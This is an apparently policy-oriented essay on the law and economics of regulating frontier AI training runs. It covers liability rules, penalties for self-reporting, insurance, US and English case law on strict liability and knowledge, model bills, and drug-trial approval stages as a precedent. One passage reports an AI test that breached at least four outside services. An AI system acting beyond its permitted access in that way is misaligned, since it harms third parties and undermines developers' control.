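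Enforcing the check takes much smaller penalties than deterring the violation. A developer that faced no other liability would save $0.275bn by skipping the check. If inspectors caught this 90% of the time, a fine of about $0.31bn would deter it. The fine would have to be about $2.2bn to stop the developer from continuing after a flag, when the whole $2bn gain is at stake. Both fines are far below $50bn because an inspector can observe the conduct directly and the developer knows when it is breaking the rule.

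### Negligence or strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take due care. Shavell finds that this can give a judgment-proof company, one whose assets y are less than the harm h it could cause, a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. If x is the cost of care and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, the best level of care minimises x + p(x)·h. Under strict liability the company can lose only y, so it minimises roughly x + p(x)·y and takes too little care. Under negligence, taking due care frees it from liability entirely instead of only making a payment less likely.

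If due care in the AI example means running the check and obeying the result, a company under negligence gains $0.225bn by taking care, compared with $0.125bn under strict liability. It would run the check if it had more than $55bn, instead of the $69bn needed under strict liability.

The disadvantage is that a careful developer does not pay for the harm the test fails to prevent. At a 5% chance of a banned model, that expected harm is $1bn. At 10%, it is $2bn, enough to make the run undesirable, but the developer would still go ahead. Strict liability would not stop this run either, because the company has too little to lose.

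A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, reverses Shavell's ranking when care costs money. Shavell had assumed that care involved effort or inconvenience, which left the company's assets untouched. If an accident would take everything the company has, it would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so strict liability makes care effectively slightly cheaper. AI testing does cost money, but the effect would hardly change the comparison because it depends on the chance of losing everything, which is only 0.5% in this example.

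### Combining permits with liability

Regulators often have to apply one standard to companies with different risks. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares this weakness with those of liability. Under liability, a company that knows its own potential harm h chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), where p(x) is the probability of causing harm, q is the probability of being sued if it does, and y is the company's assets. A regulator that knows only the average harm, E(h), chooses a standard s to minimise s + p(s)·E(h). This standard is too strict for safer companies and too lenient for more dangerous ones.

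Shavell gives an example in which companies could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. The best uniform rule, used alone, would make each spend $86.12 on care. With liability as well, the best minimum depends on how strong the threat of liability is:

| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if only one is used | Best minimum when using both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
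| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, the regulator can lower its minimum because liability makes the more dangerous companies do more than the rule requires. In the last row, liability is too weak to make any company exceed the minimum, so it adds nothing.

In 1990, Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson studied companies that do not know what level of care a court will later require. Large uncertainty can lead such companies to take too little care, and a regulatory minimum can correct this. They too found that the minimum should be lower than if regulation were used alone. AI developers face this kind of uncertainty because courts have little experience of judging whether someone tested a model properly.

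The case for a low minimum is much weaker for catastrophic AI risks. The company in Shavell's last row could still pay 60% of the worst possible harm, whereas the AI company could pay only 10%. A permit for a training run should therefore require nearly all the precautions the regulator thinks are worthwhile, rather than rely on the threat of lawsuits to induce them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes another combination, in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that volunteered to meet a higher standard of care. Certification would protect developers from tort liability when customers misuse their models. This resembles a negligence rule with the standard settled in advance, which would reduce the uncertainty that Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson describe. But others would bear the remaining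 risk of misuse, so the scheme would depend heavily on how demanding the private bodies were. Developers could choose among competing certifiers, so Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to attract business.

### Why strict liability can discourage testing

A developer's own test can provide evidence against the developer. Suppose the law imposes a $50bn fine for producing a banned model, regardless of fault. The authority would discover 20% of violations on its own, but 80% if the developer tested the model and kept the results. If the model has a 5% chance of being banned, the expected fine is $0.5bn without the test and $2bn with it.

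Running the check therefore costs the company an extra $1.5bn in expected fines, plus $0.275bn for the check itself and the abandoned runs, and saves it $0.4bn in expected damages. The company is $1.375bn better off not running the check, although the check is worth $3.725bn to society.

This happens because the fine applies even if the developer finds the capability, stops, and secures the model. Strict liability for harm instead encourages testing, because a test helps the developer avoid harm it would have to pay for. The Future of Life Institute's model bill attaches strict liability to catastrophic harm, so it would not create this particular problem.

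Requiring fault may not help, because a developer that is liable only for what it knows has a reason to avoid both testing and forecasting. A better fault rule would make the developer liable if it had not run the tests that a careful company would have run. Legislators could also make testing compulsory, but a $50bn fine would strengthen the incentive to test lightly, and inspectors would struggle to judge how hard the testers had tried.

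### Lower penalties for self-reporting

Kaplow and Shavell analyse how to make people report their own violations without making violations more attractive. A violator who stays silent expects to pay m·t·F, where m is the probability that the authority examines someone who has not reported, t is the probability that the examination detects the violation, and F is the fine. The violator will report if the penalty for a reported violation, r, is no higher than m·t·F.

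For example, the authority could examine half of the unreported models and fine an unreported violation $100bn. The expected penalty for not reporting would be 50% × 80% × $100bn = $40bn. If the penalty for reporting is also $40bn, the developer reports, and the run is as unattractive as when the authority examined every model and fined violators $50bn. The authority saves money because it does not have to look for violators who have come forward, and those violators face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one.

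Kaplow and Shavell note that if every violator reports, everyone the authority punishes after an examination is innocent and is punished because of a test error. In this example, a lawful developer would face a 2.5% chance (50% × 5%) of a $100bn fine, an expected cost of $2.5bn. As with fines for a bare flag, the authority would need further proof before imposing the penalty.

The theory also assumes that violators know what they have done, whereas an AI developer has to pay for a test to find out. At a reporting penalty of $40bn, testing does not change the developer's expected penalties, so the developer has no reason to spend $0.1bn on the test. The test finds a violation in 4% of runs, so the reporting penalty has to fall by $0.1bn / 4% = $2.5bn, to $37.5bn, to cover the cost of testing. This assumes that the authority's test errors are independent of the developer's, and that further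 checks clear up false alarms. If the developer also has to abandon flagged runs, the penalty has to fall by nearly $7bn.

An even larger reduction makes sense if reporting prevents the harm. In Kaplow and Shavell's analysis, the harm has already happened by the time someone reports it. A developer that reports a banned capability halfway through training, stops and secures the snapshot may have caused almost no harm, in which case a penalty based on expected harm would be close to zero. A penalty of $37.5bn would deter the developer from starting the checked run, even though the run is worth $0.725bn to society.

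Such leniency could encourage developers to start runs that are likely to produce banned models. A developer should therefore get the low penalty only if it gave an honest forecast, had permission to start and reported promptly. It would not qualify if it hid a forecast that the run had a 30% chance of producing a banned model, or if it continued the run after a flag.

### Larger assets, insurance and bonds

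Another response to judgment-proof companies is to put more money at stake. The simplest way is to require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell objects that this excludes companies indiscriminately. His example is a chemical plant that has expected losses of $100,000 but could cause losses of several million in a rare accident. A company might be willing to pay for the expected losses but not own enough to cover the worst case. For AI, a requirement of $1tn would leave training to a handful of giant companies, whether or not they were the most careful.

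Legislators can also extend liability to parent companies or others with enough assets and some control over the developer. Criminal penalties can deter executives when the company's losses would not, though Shavell notes that imprisonment is costly to society.

Compulsory insurance would work almost perfectly in the example if an insurer could cover the full $1tn. A fair premium would be $5bn without the check and $1bn with it, so the developer would correctly reject the unchecked run and choose the checked one. Shavell (2005) treats compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements as alternative solutions to the same problem.

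Shavell's 1986 analysis shows that compulsory full insurance removes a developer's incentive to take care if the insurer can't observe how careful the developer is, because the developer then pays the same premium whatever it does and loses nothing in an accident. An insurer could verify that a test took place, but it would have as much difficulty as a regulator in judging how well the test elicited the model's capabilities.

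Insurers would also probably refuse to sell the policy. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that private insurance suits AI harms with identifiable victims and measurable losses, such as financial losses caused by a chatbot's mistakes. For larger catastrophes such as nuclear accidents, governments sometimes have to act as the reinsurer of last resort, paying for losses above what private insurers cover. Partial insurance would not be enough in the AI example, because an extra $100bn of cover would raise the developer's expected costs to only $1bn, less than its $2bn gain. If a government covered the rest for free, taxpayers would be subsidising the dangerous run.

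A bond is money that a developer deposits in advance and loses if it breaks the rules, so the developer cannot spend the money or move it to another company before the authority collects a fine. But if tying up money costs a developer three percentage points a year more than the deposit earns, a $50bn bond costs $1.5bn a year, most of the gain from the run. A $2.2bn bond, enough to back the rule that a developer must stop after a flag, would cost $66m a year. Bonds are therefore better suited to securing the staged checks than to covering a catastrophe.

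### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed another solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It addresses uninsurable risk, meaning the risk of disasters so large that nobody could pay the damages or no functioning court would remain to award them. Because courts cannot make a developer pay after such a disaster, Weil would have them award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much larger. Developers who took catastrophic risks would then pay for them while they still could.

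In the example, the company has $100bn to lose and $2bn to gain, so a 2% chance of losing everything would deter it. The catastrophe accounts for 0.5%. The other 1.5% would have to come from smaller accidents that led to punitive damages, so these would need to be three times as likely as the catastrophe. If a banned model usually caused no trouble before a disaster, Weil's approach would not deter this run.

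Courts would also have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that never happened. US courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil's proposal would require them to award these damages in other cases too. A developer might also concentrate on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. To address this, Weil would limit these damages to cases where the same precautions reduce both risks.

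The proposal is more useful for addressing harm that a regulator did not anticipate than for enforcing a ban. It lets courts respond to a dangerous system even if no rule mentioned the relevant capability, but only after someone has been hurt. Courts could not act against a model that has a banned capability but has not yet harmed anyone.

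## Court decisions on fault, strict liability and fair notice

Courts have often judged defendants who did not know the fact that made their conduct unlawful. A seller may not know that a powder contains a narcotic, and a gun owner may not know that a rifle can fire automatically. In civil cases, judges have sometimes made people pay for damage they had no reason to expect. In criminal cases, American courts have accepted convictions without proof of such knowledge mainly where the penalties were light.

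### Paying for damage without fault

The main English precedent is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir, and they failed to seal some old mine shafts beneath it. Water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine, causing £937 of damage. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay. Under the rule, anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The rule covers only "non-natural" uses of land, which a guide from Oxford University Press describes as special uses that increase the danger to others.

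Later decisions narrowed the rule. In *Read v Lyons* (1946), a shell exploded in a munitions factory and injured an inspector working there. She lost because nothing had escaped from the factory. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1993), solvent from a tannery seeped into a water company's borehole. The tannery did not have to pay, because at the time of the spills nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of damage. In 1994, Australia's highest court stopped treating the rule as separate and made it part of negligence law.

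A developer could not use *Cambridge Water* as a defence merely because it could not tell which training run would produce a model able to carry out a cyberattack, since cyberattacks are a foreseeable kind of damage from AI. A developer whose honest forecast was wrong might therefore still have to pay if its model escaped and did damage. But the English rule protects interests in land, so it would be little help to a company whose data the model had stolen. The rule also does not make anyone liable merely for possessing something dangerous.

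### The American test applied to a training run

American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Many follow the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law by the judges, professors and lawyers of the American Law Institute. Its second edition lists six factors for courts to weigh when deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous.

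| Factor | How it might apply to a large training run |
| --- | --- |
| High risk of some harm | Disputed, because most of the danger comes from later use, theft or escape |
| Harm likely to be great | Favours strict liability if the model could help to kill many people |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Favours strict liability if good tests can miss a capability |
| Activity not in common usage | Favours strict liability for now, because few companies can afford such runs |
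| Activity unsuited to its location | Largely irrelevant, because a model can do harm far from the data centre |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Disputed, because the same model may have many beneficial uses |

Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit they do not know what it can do. That helps with the third factor, but a court would still need evidence that the risk was high and not merely unknown. The third edition of the Restatement reduces the test to two requirements: the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A small chance of an enormous harm can count as highly significant.

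Courts are less likely to impose strict liability if ordinary care would have prevented the accident. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a manufacturer whose toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, because carelessness had probably caused the leak. A court could reason the same way about a model stolen from a badly secured server. The argument for strict liability is stronger when the developer ran every reasonable test and still missed the capability.

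Developers have another defence when someone else misuses their model. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts have generally refused to make sellers of dangerous items, such as guns, strictly liable for what buyers do with them. This defence does not fit a developer whose own testing causes the harm. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI test with few safeguards that led to breaches of at least four outside services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for one of them. Porcaro concedes that the victims might still lose, because courts have traditionally applied strict liability of this kind to injuries and property damage, not to data theft.

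Common usage may become a bigger obstacle. Ramakrishnan expects AI development to become harder to call abnormally dangerous as more companies produce highly capable models. Gabriel Weil, who proposed the punitive damages discussed earlier, replies that training the most powerful models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power. But an activity can be in common usage even if only one company carries it out, as in the Restatement's example of electricity lines, which reach most buildings. A court might reason similarly about AI services with more than a billion users, although those people use the finished model rather than train it.

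Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence law could cover the decision to train a model. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil compares that decision to a driver's decision to make a trip. After an accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Ramakrishnan answers with *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan is probably right that a court could find a decision to train or release a model negligent. Proving negligence would be harder than in a drug case, because a company selling a drug already has data about it, while a developer about to start training may have only a forecast.

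### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

State legislatures could settle these disputes by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill published in July, would declare the development, training and release of the most powerful models abnormally dangerous. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run and that develop or control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm.

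A covered developer would be strictly liable if its model caused at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1bn of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer could not argue in its defence that the model had acted unexpectedly. Civil penalties would be capped at $5m per violation, except in infrastructure cases, but victims could claim their full losses separately.

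Liability under the bill depends on harm, so the bill bans no capability and requires no test or permit. The state attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, but the court would have little to enforce before a catastrophe.

The bill addresses capabilities that someone adds later. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from modified versions. The person who modified the model would be liable under the bill only if they were also a covered developer, although other laws would still apply to them.

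The bill would spare victims from having to prove negligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) adds that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that cannot test or repair the underlying model. The bill would void contracts that make other companies cover a developer's liability. Porcaro's further argument for strict liability is that juries would not have to study the latest research to decide what counts as reasonable care.

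Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit, so they might withhold useful abilities. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. The bill's high thresholds exclude almost all cases like this. The objection is stronger for attacks on infrastructure, because the ability to find software flaws helps the people who repair them as well as attackers.

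Strict liability could also affect how developers release models. An attack is easier to trace to a model on the developer's own servers, which can keep logs, than to one that anybody can download. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives developers a reason to publish weights, even though publication carries a higher risk of misuse. Under negligence, a court could count the decision to publish against the developer. The bill leaves the incentive to publish in place because victims must still prove that a particular model caused the harm.

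Record-keeping rules can also help victims who lack evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a separate model bill about defective products, would require developers to keep test results and other safety records for at least six years. If the records were missing, a court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. The same rule would help a regulator enforce staged checks.

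An Illinois bill, SB 3444, takes nearly the opposite approach to catastrophic harm. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect developers that had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A merely careless developer could therefore escape liability. Under either bill, a developer with too few assets could not pay for the worst disasters.

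### Criminal convictions without knowledge

In *United States v. Balint* (1922), prosecutors charged two men with selling opium and coca derivatives without the required order form, but did not allege that the men knew what the drugs were. The offense carried a maximum prison term of five years. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, reasoning that Congress could make sellers find out what they were selling because innocent buyers would otherwise be exposed to danger.

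This reasoning depends on the seller being able to check the product before selling it. A drug seller can have a powder analysed, but an AI developer cannot test a finished model before training it. *Balint* therefore supports penalties for releasing an untested model more strongly than penalties for producing one.

The Court extended liability to managers in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that repackaged other manufacturers' drugs and had shipped some that were mislabelled or below strength. There was no evidence that he knew about the shipments, but the Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four because he was responsible for the business that had created the danger. He received a fine and probation. Under the statute, dealers could protect themselves by getting a written guarantee from the supplier.

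*Morissette v. United States* (1952) limited the use of strict liability in criminal law. Joseph Morissette had collected old bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them for $84, believing that the Air Force had abandoned them. The Court overturned his conviction for taking government property. It distinguished traditional crimes such as theft, which require a guilty mind even if the statute does not mention one, from "public welfare" offences such as selling impure food, which usually carry small penalties and little stigma.

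In *United States v. Park* (1975), rats had infested a national supermarket chain's warehouse. The chain's president, John Park, said he had delegated the problem to subordinates. The Court upheld his conviction and $250 fine because executives with authority over food safety must look for violations and correct them. An executive who was powerless to prevent a violation would have a defence.

*Staples v. United States* (1994) is the closest of these cases to a ban on AI capabilities. Harold Staples owned a rifle that someone had modified to fire automatically, which made it an illegal unregistered machine gun. He said it had never fired automatically while he owned it and that he did not know it could. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the feature that made the rifle illegal. It relied partly on the ten-year maximum sentence, which it considered too severe for an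 offence without a guilty mind unless Congress had clearly said otherwise.

*Staples* interpreted a statute and did not declare all prison sentences without proof of knowledge unconstitutional. A clearly worded law might still allow them, but courts would probably resist a 20-year term like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill. They are more likely to accept short sentences for executives. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although the executives had not known that the eggs were contaminated. One of the two judges in the majority relied on the executives' carelessness in running the farms.

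Canada has a useful intermediate rule. Its Supreme Court held in 1978 that defendants charged with many regulatory offences can avoid conviction by proving that they took reasonable care. In 1985 it held that an offence punishable by imprisonment must allow at least this defence. Under an AI ban, this rule would require the developer to prove reasonable care, since it has the records of its forecasts and tests.

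### What a defendant must know about a drug analogue

*McFadden v. United States* (2015) concerned a law whose wording raises some of the same problems as a capability ban. US drug law lists controlled substances, but chemists can make new drugs with similar effects. Congress therefore also prohibited analogues meant for human consumption. An analogue has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of certain listed drugs, and either it has a similar or greater effect on the nervous system or a seller claims or intends that it does.

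According to the opinion on FindLaw, Stephen McFadden supplied a Virginia video store with powders known as bath salts. He compared them to cocaine and crystal meth, but often labelled them "not for human consumption". The trial judge told the jury that McFadden was guilty if he knowingly distributed a substance with the relevant effect and intended people to consume it. McFadden argued that the government also had to prove he knew the features that made the powders analogues.

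The Supreme Court rejected both positions. It said the government could prove knowledge by showing either that McFadden knew the drug laws controlled the substance, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the analogue law. The jury instructions had not fully explained this, so the Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the error mattered.

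Suppose a law made it a crime to knowingly possess a model that could break into corporate networks. Under the reasoning in *McFadden*, prosecutors could show that employees knew the model was illegal, for example because they had discussed hiding it from the regulator. They could instead show that employees knew the model could break into such networks, even if nobody at the company had read the law. A developer that knew neither fact would be innocent, even if the model was dangerous.

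In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that someone can be treated as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that cancelled a hacking test after an alarming result from a snapshot might meet that standard, but one that failed to plan enough tests probably would not. A law that relies on knowledge therefore also needs a separate duty to test.

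The second method of proof is harder to use when the prohibited feature is a matter of judgement. Chief Justice John Roberts, who disagreed with part of the majority's reasoning, compared two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone. Only hydrocodone is a controlled substance, and a person could know which one they had without knowing whether it was controlled. An AI developer might likewise know every test score without knowing whether a court would say that the model matched human performance "across a broad range of domains".

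### Offences that are complete before training ends

Prosecutors can sometimes charge an attempt before a prohibited result occurs. A person commits an attempt by intending a crime and taking a substantial step towards it. Starting to train a model on break-in exercises could be such a step. Prosecutors would have to prove the developer's purpose, but not what the unfinished model could do. In many US states, someone who voluntarily abandons an attempt has a defence, which would give the developer a reason to stop.

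The law of attempt does not cover a developer that is merely reckless about producing an illegal model. But many states punish people who recklessly create a serious risk of death or injury, even if nobody is hurt. A legislature could similarly make it an offence to start or continue training while consciously disregarding a substantial risk that the model will have a banned capability. Since "substantial" has no fixed numerical meaning, the legislature should specify which forecasts or test results require the developer to seek permission.

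A developer that had no reason to expect the capability can still commit an offence by failing to respond to it. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had a duty to act once he realised he had started a fire.

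The same principle would support a duty to stop, report and secure the model within a fixed time after a flag. Prosecutors could prove a breach from logs and messages. A developer that failed to respond in time would have broken the rule even if later tests showed the flag was a false alarm, so the penalty should reflect that failure rather than the danger of a banned model.

### Who could be liable

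The company is the easiest defendant to hold liable. Under US federal law, a company can be criminally liable for what employees do as part of their jobs if they act at least partly for its benefit. Some courts have also combined what different employees knew to decide what the company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court approved this approach for a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. Under this approach, an AI developer could be liable if its testers knew about a capability and its managers continued training without asking them. Other courts have been more cautious about combining employees' knowledge.

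*Park* could also make an executive liable for failing to prevent a violation, most obviously whoever had the authority to approve or stop the training run. A safety manager whose objections the chief executive had overruled would have a good defence. Job titles don't reliably show who has this authority, so a permit could name the person responsible for each decision to continue.

An engineer without that authority would normally be liable only for knowingly taking part in an offence, for example by falsifying a test result. Making engineers strictly liable for whatever a model turned out to do would discourage the people most likely to discover a violation from looking for one.

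Two Supreme Court cases about suppliers are relevant to compute providers. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court refused to treat suppliers of sugar and yeast as members of illegal distillers' conspiracies merely because they knew what their customers were doing. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his practice could have needed. Renting chips to an AI company is closer to selling sugar than to selling morphine, unless the provider helps a customer evade the law.

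The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill exempts compute providers that do not direct or materially shape a model's development. A capability ban could instead require them to check for a permit before supplying enough compute for a regulated training run. A provider would be liable for skipping the check, without proof of what it knew about the model.

### Vague and retroactive laws

The US Constitution requires criminal laws to give people fair notice of what is illegal and to limit arbitrary enforcement. In *McFadden*, the Supreme Court said that vagueness is less of a problem when a law requires the defendant to have acted knowingly. A strict liability crime with a vague definition is therefore especially vulnerable to challenge. Courts allow more vagueness in business regulations with civil penalties, partly because companies can ask an agency for clarification. Exporters, for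 instance, can owe civil penalties even if they were not at fault.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that required judges to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate whether it posed a serious risk of injury. A ban on anything a model "could" do with unlimited elicitation might create a similar problem, because a court would have to imagine tests that nobody had run. A law that specified the tests, tools and passing score would give clearer notice.

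The Constitution also forbids retroactive criminal punishment. A state could not imprison someone for completing a training run that was legal at the time, but it might be able to punish them for keeping the model afterwards. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia ban on possessing alcohol, even for a man who had bought his before the ban. An AI law that covered existing models would need to give owners time to test them and to secure or delete any it prohibited.

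Civil liability can apply to earlier conduct. The institute's product liability bill would apply to harm that occurs after it takes effect, regardless of when the developer trained or released the model. Its catastrophe bill does not specify whether it covers older models.

Changing the rules during a training run would also raise fair notice problems. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside penalties against television broadcasters because the regulator had changed its indecency policy after the broadcasts. An AI regulator could lower a capability threshold during a run, but it should not punish developers for what they did under the old threshold.

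A regulator may also have to stop a training run before there is time for a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago officials to seize spoiled poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could challenge the seizure in court afterwards. The ruling supports a short emergency pause after a run is flagged, followed by a prompt review. Deleting the model before the review would be harder to justify, because a successful appeal could not restore it.

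### Permits and freedom of speech

Developers might argue that a permit requirement violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to export his encryption program. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 that source code could be speech, but it later withdrew the opinion, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

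Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, since people write and discuss them, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also expect protection for text that people produce with AI. Requiring a permit to release a model could then count as a prior restraint, a requirement to get government approval before speaking. A permit system of this kind generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify any refusal.

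Mark and Scher think a well-designed permit system would probably survive a court challenge. If a court decided the rules targeted what a model could say, the government would have to show that they were narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving certain kinds of training and advice to terrorist groups, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. They think the government would have a stronger argument if it cited the risk of biological weapons rather than loss of control of AI, which some judges might find too speculative.

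A permit to start a training run should be easier to defend in court than a permit to publish weights or research, because it regulates a large computation before anyone can use the model and leaves researchers free to discuss their methods. A legislature could probably put the burden of proof on the developer to show that a planned run was safe enough to start. But if courts treated releasing the model as speech, the government would have to justify blocking the release.

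## Drug trials: permission in stages and rules for stopping

Drug companies have much the same problem as AI developers, because nobody can be sure a new drug is safe until people have taken it. In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, sold a liquid version of a common drug for throat infections after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models, begins with this case because it led to the modern system of drug approval.

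Selling an untested drug was legal in 1937, so the authorities could charge Massengill only with misbranding. The company had called its product an elixir, which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. A 1938 law required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress also required evidence from trials that the drug worked.

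### Permission at each stage

| Stage | Who takes the drug | What the company must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Animals | Enough about toxicity to justify the first human doses |
| Application to begin human trials | Nobody yet | The test data, a trial plan and qualified researchers |
| Phase 1 | Usually 20 to 80 people, often healthy | Which doses people tolerate and what side effects occur |
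| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Early signs that the drug works |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | That the benefits outweigh the risks |
| Approval | Nobody new | Substantial evidence of safety and effectiveness |
| After sale | The public | Continued reporting of serious side effects |

A drug company needs the FDA's permission at two main stages. It may begin human trials 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects, but it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

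The FDA can block a trial from starting or stop one already under way by imposing a clinical hold. Its *IND Application Procedures* (IND stands for investigational new drug) lists the grounds. The FDA can impose a hold if volunteers face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk, or if the company's briefing document for researchers is misleading. In phases 2 and 3, it can also do so if the trial's design clearly cannot meet its stated objectives.

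The grounds about missing information and poor design would be useful in an AI law. A developer with no forecast could not justify starting training by saying it knew of no danger, and a regulator could reject a weak testing plan before anyone argued about the results.

The FDA can order a hold by telephone and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. During the hold, the company cannot give the drug to new patients, and those already taking it normally stop. After the company has answered every objection, the FDA has 30 days to review the response, and the trial cannot resume until the FDA agrees. FDA guidance also allows holds when a researcher's misconduct endangers participants, because other enforcement may be too slow to protect them. In more serious cases, the FDA can withdraw permission altogether. The eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination* then requires the company to end all its trials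 of the drug and recall or otherwise deal with unused supplies.

A company breaks the law if it tests a drug on people without permission, hides safety data or continues a trial after a hold, and executives can be liable for such violations even if they did not know about them. The company does not commit an offence merely because its drug proves harmful in a properly authorised trial. Drug law therefore relies mainly on conduct rules at the stage when the result is least certain. Two disasters in Europe, which has a similar system of permission, show how much safety depends on what those rules require.

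### London, 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero designed to stimulate certain immune cells, as a possible treatment for leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men became the first people to receive it, and two others received a placebo, at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital. The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated.

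The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) records that the first infusion began at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00, and that symptoms appeared one to two hours after an infusion. By midnight all six men who had received the drug needed intensive care. They survived, but *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody research, reports that some suffered permanent injuries. If the researchers had waited a few hours after treating the first man, they would probably have spared the other five.

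TeGenero had considered this type of reaction, in which the immune system releases a flood of inflammatory chemicals. An immunologist had written on the company's notepaper that the risk was low but could not be completely excluded. The British regulator's medical assessor judged the balance of benefit and risk favourable and did not question the time between infusions, and the ethics committee did not query the plan to treat eight people within two hours. Nobody had changed the schedule to allow for the forecast danger. A projection duty for AI could fail in the same way unless the developer had to say what it would do if an unlikely but serious forecast came true.

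The animal tests had missed the danger, and researchers later suggested that the drug's target behaves differently in humans and monkeys. There had been some warning, though. The review *TGN1412* reports that monkeys had released low levels of the same chemicals and that the company had done too few tests on human cells. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* reports that the government's expert group, led by Gordon Duff, recommended outside advice on riskier drugs, more ways of calculating the first dose, and giving new drugs to one volunteer at a time.

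### Rennes, 2016

BIA 10-2474, from the Portuguese company Bial, blocks an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. A French contractor, Biotrial, tested it on 90 people in Rennes. According to the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), which the French medicines regulator, ANSM, commissioned, volunteers first took single doses of up to 100 mg without serious harm. Other groups then took 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg daily for ten days, also without serious harm.

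The next group started on 50 mg a day on 6 January 2016. On the evening of the fifth day, one of its six volunteers taking the drug went to hospital in a serious condition. At 8:00 the next morning, Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose without waiting for the results of his brain scan. It stopped the trial later that day. The first volunteer died. Of the other five, two still had neurological symptoms when they left hospital, two had milder symptoms and recovered, and one reported no symptoms.

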